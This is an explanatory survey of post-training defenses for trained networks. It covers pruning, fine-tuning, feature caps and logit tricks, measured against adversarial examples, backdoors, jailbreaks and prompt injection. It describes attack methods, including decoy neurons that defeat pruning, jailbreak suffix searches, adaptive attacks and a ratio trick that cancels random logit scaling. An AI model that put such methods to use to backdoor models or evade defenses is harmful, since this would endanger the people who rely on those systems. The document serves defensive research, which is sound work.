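# Defending a trained neural network by editing its internal features

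## Where a defender can intervene in a trained network

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, combines them using stored values (its weights), applies a simple function and passes on a new list. Training sets the weights, which normally stay the same afterwards, while the numbers passed between layers change with every input. These numbers are the network's features, or activations, and all the features at one layer form a feature vector.

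Attackers can make a finished network misbehave in several ways, and the people who run it often cannot retrain it. The training data may be private, the cost may be too high, or the model may have been downloaded from somebody else. A post-training defense works on the finished model, usually with a small set of clean examples. *SoK* (Abad, Krček et al., 2025) surveyed 183 defenses against backdoor attacks and found that nearly 60% were post-training. Some post-training defenses edit the network's weights, some edit its output, and others edit its internal features while it runs.

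### The four places

A defender chooses a layer at which to split the network into two parts, h and g, where h is everything up to and including that layer and g is everything after it. The whole network is then f(x) = g(h(x)), where x is the input and h(x) is the feature vector at the chosen layer. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a separate feature vector for each token at each layer. Its defender therefore chooses token positions as well as a layer.

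The notation gives four places to act:

- The input. The defender runs f(p(x)), where p might resize an image or paraphrase a prompt.
- The weights. The defender replaces g or h with a modified version and runs the new network on the original input.
- The features. The defender runs g(e(h(x))), where e is the feature edit and g and h keep their original weights.
- The outputs. The defender runs r(f(x)), where r might round the scores, add noise to them or block a reply.

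*Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the third form, inserting one small trainable layer between two frozen ones. Abad and colleagues instead sort defenses into input, feature and parameter domains, and their feature domain includes detectors that inspect the features without altering them. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) puts changes to weights and activations in a single category, separate from changes to the input. Weight edits and feature edits do overlap, since a defender can rewrite some feature edits as weight edits with identical results.

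A feature edit can also be fixed or per-input. A fixed edit applies the same preset rule to every query. A per-input edit requires solving a small optimization problem for each query, which delays the response.

### A network with three features and two classes

Suppose a classifier tells cats from dogs and computes three features at the chosen layer. The rest of the network, g, is a single layer with six weights. The cat score equals the first feature, the dog score equals the second plus the third, and the higher score wins. A photograph of a cat has features (4, 1, 0), so it scores 4 for cat and 1 for dog. An attacker adds a pattern to the photograph that raises the third feature to 6. The dog score rises to 7, so the network classifies the photograph as a dog.

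A defender could edit a weight, such as by setting the third feature's weight in the dog score to zero, or edit a feature, such as by capping the third feature at 2. The table lists the cat score first, then the dog score.

| Input | Features | No defense | Weight edit | Feature edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (4, 1, 0) | 4, 1: cat | 4, 1: cat | 4, 1: cat |
| Same cat, attacked | (4, 1, 6) | 4, 7: dog | 4, 1: cat | 4, 3: cat |
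| First dog | (2, 1, 2) | 2, 3: dog | 2, 1: cat | 2, 3: dog |
| Second dog | (4, 5, 2) | 4, 7: dog | 4, 5: dog | 4, 7: dog |

Both edits make the network classify the attacked cat correctly, but the weight edit makes it misclassify the first dog, whose score depended on the feature the defender removed. All four inputs are classified correctly if the dog score counts the second feature 1.5 times and the third 0.3 times, but to find these weights the defender has to search over six numbers instead of one. A larger attack can still defeat them, because a weight in this layer multiplies its feature however large the feature becomes. An attacker who pushes the third feature to 10 gets a dog score of 4.5, which beats the cat score of 4, whereas the cap keeps the dog score at 3.

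An output edit has less information to work with. The attacked cat and the second dog produce the same scores, 4 and 7, so any rule that turns those scores into "cat" gets the second dog wrong. The defender can still hide or blur the scores, which helps if the attacker is learning from them. Output edits work better when the harm is visible in the output, such as a leaked secret. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defense configurations against an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from a language model. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a filter in ordinary application code, which checked replies before delivery, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

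Feature edits have the same limitation one stage earlier. If the attacker can alter the cat photograph until its features are (4, 5, 2), the same as the second dog's, no edit at that layer can separate the two.

### The threats and the defender's resources

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that the model misclassifies it. In the usual test on CIFAR-10, a set of small color images in ten classes, the attacker may change each color value by at most 8 steps out of 255. A white-box attacker knows the whole model and uses its gradients, which show how a small change in each pixel would shift the model's scores. A query-based attacker sees only the model's outputs. The US standards institute NIST (2025) divides query-based attacks into score-based ones, where the model returns its confidence, and decision-based ones, where it returns only a label. NIST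 notes that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The defender has the trained model and controls how it runs, but does not know which inputs an attacker has altered.

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants during training to make the model give a chosen answer whenever a trigger pattern appears. The model behaves normally on ordinary inputs, so a buyer who tests it sees nothing wrong. Zhu and colleagues assume the defender has the suspect model and a few clean examples but doesn't know the trigger or the chosen answer. In their experiments, they give every defense 5% of the clean training set. Abad and colleagues consider access to clean training data unrealistic for models that spread through public repositories, and suggest assuming that the defender has similar data from another source.

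A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) describes three ways of producing one. People write role-play framings by hand. Optimization programs use the model's internals to find a suffix, usually gibberish, that makes refusal unlikely. A second language model can also write prompts, revising each attempt after reading the reply. The attacker controls the prompt, but the defender runs the model and can change what happens inside it. Editing features requires this internal access, so a customer who reaches the model only through a hosted interface cannot do it.

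Prompt injection hides instructions in text that a model retrieves, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. The user is the victim, unlike in a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker. NIST attributes the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through one channel. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) defends against this threat by editing features, and assumes that the attacker controls only what the model's tools return. The defender needs access to the running model's internals and a record of which tokens came from tools, but does not need to know which of those tokens are malicious.

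### Yardsticks

Two measures show how much a defense reduces a model's performance when nobody is attacking. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that a classifier gets right. Benign utility is how well a language model does ordinary tasks with the defense on. Russinovich reports it as a percentage of the undefended model's performance.

Robust accuracy and attack success rate both measure protection. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier still gets right after an attacker has altered them within a stated limit. Attack success rate is the share of attempts that make the model do what the attacker wanted. The two do not always add up to 100%. For example, if a backdoored classifier should answer "cat", the attacker wants "dog" and the repaired model answers "truck", the attack has failed but the answer is still wrong. A model can also achieve a low attack success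 rate by refusing to do anything, so Russinovich rejects any configuration that reaches zero successful attacks by making the model stop acting.

A defense is hard to judge without knowing how much it reduces the network's accuracy on clean inputs, and many papers don't report this. In the survey by Abad and colleagues, about 65% of papers on backdoor defenses at AI conferences reported attack success, but only about 48% reported clean accuracy. At security conferences, the shares were about 80% and 39%.

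Inference overhead is the extra time or computation that a defense adds to each query, relative to the undefended model. Croce and colleagues timed nine image defenses that run an optimization for every query and found that they took 2 to 518 times as long as ordinary inference. *MOAT* (2026), which defends image models against inputs that make them waste computation, compares defenses that alter the input image. Cleaning an image with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, took 482 times as much computation as the small classifier it protected, while MOAT's random resizing and similar light transformations added 0.57%. The diffusion step takes the same amount of computation whatever the classifier's size, so the multiple fell to 131 for a larger classifier.

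The search space is the set of settings among which the defender must choose. It can be measured by the number of free values in the finished defense and by the number of configurations the defender tried along the way. Free values matter because clean examples are scarce. With many weights and few examples, many settings fit the examples equally well, including some that keep the backdoor or damage the model on inputs the defender never checked. Zhu and colleagues give this, along with the computation needed to optimize everything, as a reason for training one inserted layer and freezing the rest. A defense with few free values can still require many trials. Russinovich's finished defense consists of one direction in feature space, a few layers and a strength, and the direction is computed by subtracting averages rather than by searching over its individual numbers. But the procedure generates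 many candidate directions and discards most of them.

The attacker also searches, but over inputs and usually after the defender has finished. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that a well-known program for finding jailbreak suffixes runs 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce 20 tokens. The size of one search doesn't predict the size of the other. A defender may spend weeks tuning a million weights and leave a weakness that an attacker finds in ten queries. A single well-placed cap, on the other hand, might make far more work for the attacker than it took the defender to add.

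### Attackers who know the defense

In the cat example, the cap stopped an attacker who raised the third feature to 6. An attacker who knows about the cap can instead raise the third feature only to 2 and the second to 3. The features are then (4, 3, 2), the dog score is 5, and the cap has no effect. In a test that used only the old pattern, the defense would have appeared completely successful.

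An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense, and its results often differ greatly from those of a fixed test set. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, adjusting the method to each. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Feature edits are also vulnerable to adaptive attacks. In tests by Croce and colleagues, a classifier whose activations were corrected at every layer kept 34.5% robust accuracy when the attack ignored the defense, but only 5.6% when the attack took it into account.

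Attackers described as "adaptive" differ in how much they know about the defense, so results should be reported with what the attacker knew and could do. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), even the non-adaptive attacker knows the website and the user's task but shows a fixed pop-up, while the adaptive attacker rewrites the attack in response to feedback from the defended system. Russinovich tests three attackers with increasing knowledge: one who only sends queries, one who rebuilds the defense from its published recipe, and one who has the exact vector in use. For randomized defenses, researchers conventionally assume that the attacker knows the procedure and its settings but cannot predict the random draw.

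Many real attackers know much less than a white-box attack assumes. NIST describes white-box assumptions as very strong and query-only attacks as the most practical. Nasr and colleagues respond with the cryptographic principle that a system should stay secure when its design is public. They add that a defense offers no real computational barrier if it can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors. The objection is still partly valid for a hosted model whose owner keeps the defense secret and limits queries, which is a reason to report results against both kinds of attacker. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports both and uses the gap between them to diagnose how each defense fails.

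One successful adaptive attack proves that a defense has a weakness, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the defense is strong, because the attacker may have searched badly. Measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. About 58% of the defenses in Abad and colleagues' survey considered an adaptive attacker at all.

### Why the layer matters

Later layers can magnify a change made at an early layer. When Zhu and colleagues inserted their trainable layer at different depths of an image classifier, accuracy dropped at the shallow positions, where even minor disturbances made the final output unstable. Deeper positions worked better because benign and backdoor features were more distinct there. Language models seem to behave similarly. *Plato's Form* (2026), a method for removing backdoors from them, leaves the lower layers unchanged on the grounds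 that they carry basic vocabulary and syntax, and that heavy changes to them can make the output incoherent.

The clearest numbers on where to intervene come from *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026), which tries to disable a backdoor by removing selected directions from LoRA weights, a small set of values that fine-tuning adds to a language model. Without any defense, the attack succeeded 60.4% of the time. With the total size of the change held equal, editing layers 16 to 23 cut that to 12.5%, while editing layers 0 to 7 raised it to 70.8% and editing layers 8 to 15 raised it to 66.7%. The early and middle edits also made the model produce the attacker's text on 66.7% of clean inputs, up from 8.3%. The paper's explanation is that these edits disrupted normal instruction following, so the model produced the memorized text instead. In an earlier comparison that did not hold the size equal,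 editing only the MLP blocks, one type of component, appeared to eliminate the attack, but at equal size the attack still succeeded 30.4% of the time.

Waiting until the last layers to edit is also risky, because the useful signal may be mostly gone by then, as in the cat whose features had become identical to a dog's. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) observed that the disturbance from an adversarial image grows as it moves through a classifier, until spurious activations can overwhelm the real ones. *DeepDefense* (2025) similarly reports that defenses at isolated layers often fail to stop the disturbance from spreading, though it does so to argue for its own method of training every layer. The best depth therefore depends on the attack, since the edit has to come late enough for the harmful part to stand out but early enough for the useful part to survive.

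In a language model, the same problem arises across positions in the text. Russinovich could suppress injected commands to call the wrong tool by editing the features of the retrieved tokens as the model read them. When the injection instead changed a detail inside a legitimate call, such as the recipient of an email, the probes could not detect the decision at the earlier positions tested. They could detect it only as the model wrote that detail, and steering the features at that stage did not remove it either.

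## Editing the weights, and how large that search is

Most post-training defenses against backdoors change the network's weights. They build on two methods, switching off neurons and continuing to train on clean data. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) tested the two separately and then combined them.

### Switching off silent neurons

A backdoored network has to recognize a trigger that ordinary inputs never contain, so some of its neurons may respond to the trigger and to little else. The pruning defense removes neurons that stay silent on clean inputs. In an image classifier, a "neuron" here means a whole channel, which is one filter's output across the image. The steps are:

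1. Run clean examples through the network and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Remove the least active neuron and measure clean accuracy again.
3. Continue in order of increasing activity, and stop when accuracy falls below a preset limit.

Liu and colleagues tried this pruning method on backdoored networks that recognized faces, spoken digits and traffic signs. Removing the first neurons made no difference, because neither clean nor triggered inputs used them. Pruning then reached the backdoor neurons, and attack success dropped sharply once 68% to 82% of the layer was gone, while clean accuracy stayed close to its original level. Stopping at a 4% loss of accuracy cut attack success from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

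The same paper also describes an attack that defeats its defense. The attacker prunes the network first, trains the backdoor into the remaining neurons, and puts the removed neurons back as decoys. The defender's pruning then removes the decoys and leaves the backdoor. On the face network, attack success didn't drop until clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. Backdoors can also end up in neurons that process normal inputs without the attacker planning it. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) found this in attacks that alter training inputs but leave their labels correct. Pruning until clean accuracy fell by 4 points reduced attack success by at most 28 points, and in three cases not at all.

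Later methods use a better test than whether a neuron is silent. Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) disturbs the neurons and removes the most vulnerable ones. In *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025) learn a mask that multiplies each channel by a number between 0 and 1. They pair it with an inverse mask, which removes the channels needed for clean images and keeps the suspicious ones. The defender looks for image changes that fool the inverse-masked network, treats them as stand-ins for the unknown trigger, and adjusts the mask until they stop working.

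Dunnett and colleagues point out that most pruning methods in practice apply the mask to the activations while the network runs, so pruning is on the border between weight edits and feature edits. It falls on the weight side because the defender can permanently delete a pruned channel from the model.

### Fine-tuning on clean examples

Fine-tuning continues the original training on a small clean set, usually with a low learning rate, so each step changes the weights only slightly. The size of a weight's update depends on the activity of the neurons it connects, so the weights of a neuron that is inactive on every clean example don't change. Fine-tuning can therefore leave a backdoor in those neurons intact.

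Pruning and fine-tuning compensate for each other's weaknesses. Pruning removes the inactive neurons, and if the attacker has moved the backdoor into active ones, fine-tuning can still act on it. The table gives clean accuracy followed by attack success, both in percent, from the experiments by Liu and colleagues. The last column gives results against the attacker who uses decoys.

| Network | No defense | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Fine-pruning, decoy attack |
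|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 97.8 / 100 | 97.8 / 0 | 97.8 / 0 | 97.7 / 0 |
| Speech | 99.0 / 77.0 | 99.0 / 43.5 | 98.8 / 2.0 | 98.6 / 0 |
| Traffic signs | 84.9 / 99.1 | 85.7 / 92.1 | 87.3 / 28.8 | 87.4 / 36.6 |

The traffic-sign attack is harder to stop because any wrong answer counts as a success for the attacker. Fine-tuning took a few minutes on high-end hardware, while training a network like AlexNet from scratch could take more than six days at the time.

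### Fine-tuning against simulated triggers

A defender who knew the trigger could easily repair the network by adding the trigger to clean images, keeping the correct labels and fine-tuning. Without the trigger, the defender has to simulate one. The defender uses the network's gradients to find a small change to a clean image that produces a wrong answer, trains the network to classify the changed image correctly, and repeats the search on the updated network. The defender hopes that a backdoor makes wrong answers easy to produce, so that the search will tend to find the backdoor.

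I-BAU searches for a single change that fools the model on many images, while SAU searches for changes that fool both the original model and the partly repaired one. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Zhu and colleagues, ten attacks succeeded 93.6% of the time on average against undefended models, which had 93.0% accuracy on clean images. I-BAU cut average attack success to 6.6% but also cut accuracy to 88.7%. Fine-pruning kept accuracy at 92.4% and cut average attack success to 13.1%, though one attack still succeeded 67.7% of the time.

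### Edits confined to part of a language model

A language model has far more weights, so a defender may prefer to change only a few layers. *Layer-Level Self-Exposure and Patch* (Ouyang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) does this to defend against jailbreaks, using a method called Layer-AdvPatcher. The method builds on the observation that harmful replies often begin with a word such as "sure".

The method converts the features at each layer into word probabilities and finds the layers that most favor words signaling compliance when the prompt is harmful. It then trains the layer that favors them most so that the model gives harmful answers, and uses the resulting model to generate varied examples of those answers. Finally, it returns to the original model and trains the selected layers to make such answers less likely, with a penalty that keeps the model's behavior on ordinary text close to the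 original. The method edited layers 29 and 30 in Mistral-7B and layers 30 and 31 in Llama-2-7B.

The results were mixed. On Mistral, a judging model rated the replies to two jailbreak methods as less harmful after the edit, but both attacks succeeded more often. The success rate rose from 41.4% to 58.7% for GCG, which searches for a suffix to add to the prompt, and from 62.5% to 75.0% for PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the prompt. On Llama 2 the same two rates fell slightly, to 13.5% and 34.1%, while the rate for a third attack rose from 62% to 70%. Average quality scores on harmless prompts barely changed, going from 4.54 to 4.53 out of 5 on Mistral and from 4.44 to 4.51 on Llama 2. This is decent evidence that a local edit can preserve ordinary performance, but it does little to show that the edit stops jailbreaks.

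Attacks succeeded more often when the edit changed everything in the chosen layers than when it changed only selected parts. For Mistral, the final version changed only the query and value matrices and a normalization step. Those matrices still hold about 42 million weights, nearly four times as many as a whole ResNet-18, a common image classifier.

Backdoors in language models have also resisted pruning. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) tested a sentiment classifier with a backdoor triggered by a sentence structure. After ordinary fine-tuning, the trigger still flipped 41.7% of labels. The best pruning method reduced this to 28.1%, with slightly higher clean accuracy.

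### Counting the values

The argument against editing the whole network is that it takes too much computation and more clean examples than the defender has. The strength of this argument depends on how many values the defender has to set. That number varies widely, even within one ResNet-18 that sorts images into ten classes. The network's last stage produces 512 channels. The main part of the neural polarizer that Zhu and colleagues propose is a layer inserted there, which computes each new channel from all the old ones and so has 512 × 512 weights. The last column of the table assumes 500 clean images, which is 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set.

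| What the defender sets | Free values | Values per clean image |
|---|---|---|
| Every weight | about 11 million | about 22,000 |
| An inserted 512-by-512 layer | 262,144 | 524 |
| An on/off switch for each of 512 channels | 512 | about 1 |
| One activation cap for each of four stages | 4 | 0.008 |
| The variance of added noise | 1 | 0.002 |
| An output temperature, which divides every class score | 1 | 0.002 |

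The 512 switches alone allow 2^512 different masks, a number with 155 digits. Fine-Pruning avoids testing them all by ranking the channels and choosing only where to stop pruning, which leaves at most 512 masks to test. Learned masks let each switch take values between 0 and 1, so that gradients can guide the search. Setting the four caps can also require a large search. With 20 candidate levels each, the caps have 160,000 combinations, although tuning one cap at a time takes only 80 trials.

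A search over millions of values can still be quick. In fine-tuning, one backward pass computes which way to move all 11 million weights. With 500 images in batches of 50, ten passes over the data take 100 steps. *Patronus* (2025) reports that purifying all of the roughly 110 million parameters of BERT, a language model, converged quickly and needed 15 GB of graphics memory. The computational half of the argument against editing the weights is therefore weak for small and medium-sized networks, but stronger for models with billions of weights.

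### When a few hundred images are enough

If the other half of the argument is right, fine-tuning on a few hundred images will damage clean accuracy. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) tested this by running the same defenses on poisoned CIFAR-10 classifiers and on matching classifiers that had never been poisoned. Any accuracy a never-poisoned model loses is due to the defense itself, since that model has no backdoor to remove.

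With 500 clean images, fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.02 lowered the never-poisoned models' accuracy by only 0.28 percentage points, but it failed to remove the backdoor from any of the ten poisoned models. Fine-pruning, which cut 30% of channels, removed the backdoor from nine of the ten and lowered the never-poisoned models' accuracy by 3.79 points. With all 50,000 training images, that drop shrank to 0.28 points.

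The strength of the edit mattered as much as the amount of data. In a test with 2,500 clean images, fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.02 removed the backdoor from two of eight models, and those two lost an average of 1.2 points of accuracy. Raising the rate to 0.05 removed it from all eight but increased the average accuracy loss to 4.3 points. Gentle fine-tuning on a small set preserves accuracy partly because it leaves most of the model, including the backdoor, unchanged.

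Some backdoors are easy to remove. When Xu and colleagues used the standard BackdoorBench toolkit, which fine-tunes for 100 passes over the data instead of 10, fine-tuning removed a simple patch trigger in all 11 runs. It lowered accuracy by about 1 point in the poisoned models and 0.13 points in the never-poisoned ones. But against four other attacks, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and a related distillation method succeeded in only 1 of 69 runs.

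Dunnett and colleagues compared defenses over a wider range of attacks, datasets and architectures, with 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class (20, 100 or 1,000 images in total for CIFAR-10). The table gives the median percentage reduction in clean accuracy, followed by the median attack success rate. FT-SAM is a form of fine-tuning that favors weights whose performance changes little when they are altered.

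| Defense | 2 per class | 10 per class | 100 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | 3.2 / 29.5 | 6.2 / 6.0 | 0.4 / 12.4 |
| ANP | 0.0 / 51.4 | 0.0 / 25.2 | 0.0 / 16.7 |
| Invertible masks | 17.3 / 5.6 | 9.8 / 4.7 | 6.5 / 4.2 |
| FT-SAM | 19.0 / 4.6 | 3.6 / 4.8 | 0.0 / 3.3 |
| SAU | 23.5 / 1.9 | 11.6 / 2.0 | 4.5 / 2.3 |

The scarcity argument holds for the fewest images per class, at the left of the table, where both fine-tuning methods stop the attacks but ruin the model. By 100 images per class, FT-SAM's median accuracy loss is almost zero. The invertible masks fit the argument less well. They have only two learned numbers per channel, or fewer than 10,000 for a ResNet-18, but with two images per class they lost almost as much accuracy as FT-SAM, which can change every weight. The number of free values alone clearly doesn't determine how much accuracy is lost, although the masks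 did restore more correct answers than FT-SAM on triggered images.

Published accuracy losses can also mislead because of how the poisoned model was trained. Xu and colleagues found that BackdoorBench undertrains the models for three of its attacks because their learning rate never drops as it should. Fine-tuning these models finishes their training, so it appears to improve accuracy. For one of these attacks, WaNet, three defenses raised the accuracy of never-poisoned models by an average of 1.84 points. After the researchers corrected the learning-rate schedule, the same defenses lowered it by 0.78 points.

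More data does not guarantee a repair either. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) fine-tuned a backdoored document retriever on 27,500 clean samples, with and without pruning. Answer quality remained 23 to 30 points lower on triggered queries than on clean ones. On a 7-billion-parameter language model, Xu and colleagues found no trend in accuracy loss as the clean set grew from 250 to 4,000 examples, though they attribute the scatter to unstable training runs. In a separate set of 17 fine-tuning configurations, those that removed the backdoor lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by at least 5.4 points. The six with smaller losses left attack success between 44% and 96%.

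### Small searches and their limits

Editing weights can also require only a small search. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repair models that take both images and text, using 64 clean samples and the public weights from which the attacker started. Their method, OrthoPurify, fine-tunes the public weights for eight steps to find the ten main directions in which clean training moves them. It then compares these with the ten main directions in the suspect model, and counts a suspect direction as hijacked if it is more than 50 degrees from every clean one.

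The edit is one subtraction. If ΔW is the difference between the suspect weights and the public ones, and the columns of D are the hijacked directions, the new weights are

W_new = W_suspect − ΔW D Dᵀ.

This removes the part of the change that lies along the hijacked directions and keeps the rest. Attack success fell to 0% for six attacks on two models and two tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning gave inconsistent results on the same models. In one case it reduced attack success to 0.2% but also cut the score for answering questions about images from 83.6 to 8.7, and in another it left attack success at 98.4%.

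OrthoPurify needs so few samples because the defender has the public starting weights, which reveal much of what the attacker changed. A defender who has only the finished model cannot use the method. Yang and colleagues also tested an attacker who trained the backdoor to stay close to the clean directions. The defense still reached 0%, but only after they lowered the threshold from 50 to 20 degrees in response, and the attacker did not get to adapt to the new threshold.

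Restricting the search also limits the repairs it can find. When OrthoPurify compared only three directions instead of ten, several attacks kept high success rates. An on/off mask cannot fix a channel that carries both the trigger and useful information, because it must keep or remove the whole channel. An output temperature is even more limited. It divides every class score by the same positive number, which leaves their order unchanged, so it cannot correct any misclassified image.

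### The cost of running the edited model

Weight edits have a practical advantage over most other defenses because they require extra computation only once. Fine-tuning and OrthoPurify change the values of the model's weights but not how many there are, so each query takes the same amount of computation as before. Yang and colleagues compared their edit with two defenses that intervene on every query. Their edit required less total computation than one of them after 16 queries and the other after 68.

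Pruning can also make the model faster, which was its original purpose. The speedup comes from deleting channels rather than just multiplying them by zero, because deletion removes the weights that feed into and out of them. If a defender deletes 30% of the channels in every layer, a typical middle layer keeps 70% of its inputs and 70% of its outputs, so it needs about half as many multiplications.

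## Changing only the outputs

An output edit changes only what the model returns, which for an image classifier is usually one score per class. The raw scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 100%. Users want these probabilities as a measure of the model's confidence, but a query-based attacker can use them too.

A score-based attacker tracks the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. The model misclassifies the image once the margin turns negative. The attacker makes a small change to the image, submits it and keeps the change if the margin falls. Square attack, which alters square patches at random positions, works this way. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reports that Square attack cut a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 94.8% to 39.4% within 100 queries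 and to 0.1% within 2,500.

### Reversing the trend in the scores

Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA) changes the logits so that the reported margin misleads the attacker. The defender divides the possible margins into intervals of length τ and reverses the trend inside each one. If the true margin is l, the midpoint of its interval is c = (⌊l/τ⌋ + ½)τ, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The simplest version, AAA-linear, then aims for

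reported margin = c − (l − c) = 2c − l.

Chen and colleagues set τ to 6, so the intervals run from 0 to 6, from 6 to 12 and so on. Suppose an image has a true margin of 10. The midpoint of its interval is 9, so the model reports 8. If a change lowers the true margin to 9, the reported margin rises to 9 and the attacker discards the change. If a change raises the true margin to 11, the reported margin falls to 7, so the attacker keeps the change and moves further from success. The reported margin is positive whenever the true one is, so the predicted label stays the same.

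AAA also tries to make the model's confidence more accurate, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. For every query, it runs 100 optimization steps that move the logits toward both the misleading margin and a better confidence value. The edit is therefore per-input, but on CIFAR-10 it optimizes only ten logits. It increased the time per image by about 14%, from 1.016 to 1.163 milliseconds. Using 20 steps reduced that increase to 2% but lowered robust accuracy after 100 queries from 81.4% to 79.3%.

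After 2,500 queries of Square attack, the classifier with AAA-linear had 80.6% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy was 94.8%, the same as without the defense. A network trained on adversarial examples had 67.4% robust accuracy under the same attack and 87.0% clean accuracy.

These results assume that the attacker doesn't know about the reversal. An attacker who does can keep the changes that raise the reported margin. This strategy cut AAA-linear's robust accuracy after 100 queries from 81.4% to 57.3%. Chen and colleagues responded with AAA-sine, in which the reported margin rises and falls in a wave. Its robust accuracy against the same attacker was 76.4%.

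A slightly better attack also defeats the wave. The attacker searches in one direction until progress stops, then switches to the other, and repeats. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) tested this attack on ImageNet, a large set of photographs. The robust accuracy of the RegNet-Y classifier fell from 61.7% to 41.5% with AAA-sine and from 79.9% to 17.5% with AAA-linear. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) used a similar tactic against AAA-sine on CIFAR-10, which raised attack success from 45.8% to 81.4%, although successful attacks took 2,946 queries on average instead of 115.

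Fu and colleagues' own defense cuts each interval into 50 narrow slices. The reported margin rises with the true margin in half of the slices and falls in the other half, so neither search direction is reliable for long. RegNet-Y kept at least 66.3% robust accuracy against all four versions of Square attack they tried. The lowest accuracy came from a version that sometimes accepts a worse image to escape a dead end. That version is generally weak, since it left even the undefended RegNet-Y at 61.5%, while the ordinary version reduced it to 3.1%. A better-designed attack could well push the defended model's accuracy below 66.3%.

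### Multiplying the scores by a random number

Random Logit Scaling is simpler. For each query, the defender draws a random positive number m and multiplies every logit by it:

z′ = m × z, with m drawn uniformly between a and b.

The defender has only two values to choose, a and b. Dashtbani and colleagues mostly use 0.5 for a and either 10 or 1,000 for b. Like an output temperature, m leaves the order of the classes unchanged, so clean accuracy stays the same. The confidence does change. Softmax probabilities depend on exponentials of the logits, so for any two classes i and j,

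p′ᵢ / p′ⱼ = (pᵢ / pⱼ)ᵐ.

With two classes and logits of 2 and 1, the model gives the first class a probability of 73%. Multiplying the logits by an m of 0.5 lowers that to 62%, and an m of 3 raises it to 95%. An attacker who compares the scores of two images can't tell whether the difference comes from the images or from m.

The defense cut Square attack's success rate on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 from 100% to 59.9% with b at 10 and to 43.1% with b at 1,000. It was less effective against NES, an attack that estimates gradients from many queries, which still succeeded 73.0% of the time with b at 1,000. The defense also made the model's confidence scores less reliable. The average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 2.7 percentage points to 4.0 with b at 10 and to 4.5 with b at 1,000.

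An attacker can reduce the effect of m by submitting the same image repeatedly and averaging the scores. With b at 10, Square attack succeeded 40.5% of the time without averaging, 55.5% with ten queries per image and, in a separate test, 74.1% with 100. An attacker may also be able to get around the defense with fewer queries. Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the model returns the scaled logits, and every gap between two logits contains the same factor m. Dividing the gap between the first and second classes by the gap between the first and third cancels m. For logits of 5, 3 and 1, this ratio is 0.5 whatever m is. The ratio reaches zero just as the label is about to change, so an attacker could follow it with one query per image. The published adaptive tests used averaging instead.

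### Why the label stays wrong

Both methods preserve almost all clean accuracy because they keep the predicted label. If r is the output edit, then r(f(x)) and f(x) have the same top class for every input x, including adversarial examples. The defense therefore can't correct the model's answer on an adversarial example and can only make such an example harder to find. It doesn't help if the attacker found the example on a copy of the model, or by a method that doesn't use the scores.

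Label-only attacks are of the latter type. They start from an image that the model already misclassifies and move it closer to the original image while checking that the label stays wrong. Chen and colleagues put these attacks outside AAA's scope and argue that they are too slow to matter much. In one of their tests, a label-only attack called RamBo left an undefended classifier with 94.1% accuracy after 2,500 queries, while the Square attack left it with 0.3%.

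Other label-only attacks are more effective. Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, tested SignFlip on CIFAR-10. Under this attack, ResNet50 had 20.5% robust accuracy undefended and 20.4% with AAA. VGG19, another image classifier, had 6.4% undefended and 5.7% with AAA. They also found that RayS, another label-only attack, did more damage than the score-based attacks they tried.

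Neither AAA nor any other output edit that preserves the labels could raise the ResNet50's 20.5% against SignFlip, because the attack would receive the same labels. This is true even if the model returns only the label, without scores. To do better, a defender has to let some labels change. Adding random noise to the input raised the ResNet50 to 85.5% against SignFlip, and adding it to hidden features raised it to 82.5%. These defenses lowered clean accuracy by 4.1 and 5.6 points, respectively.

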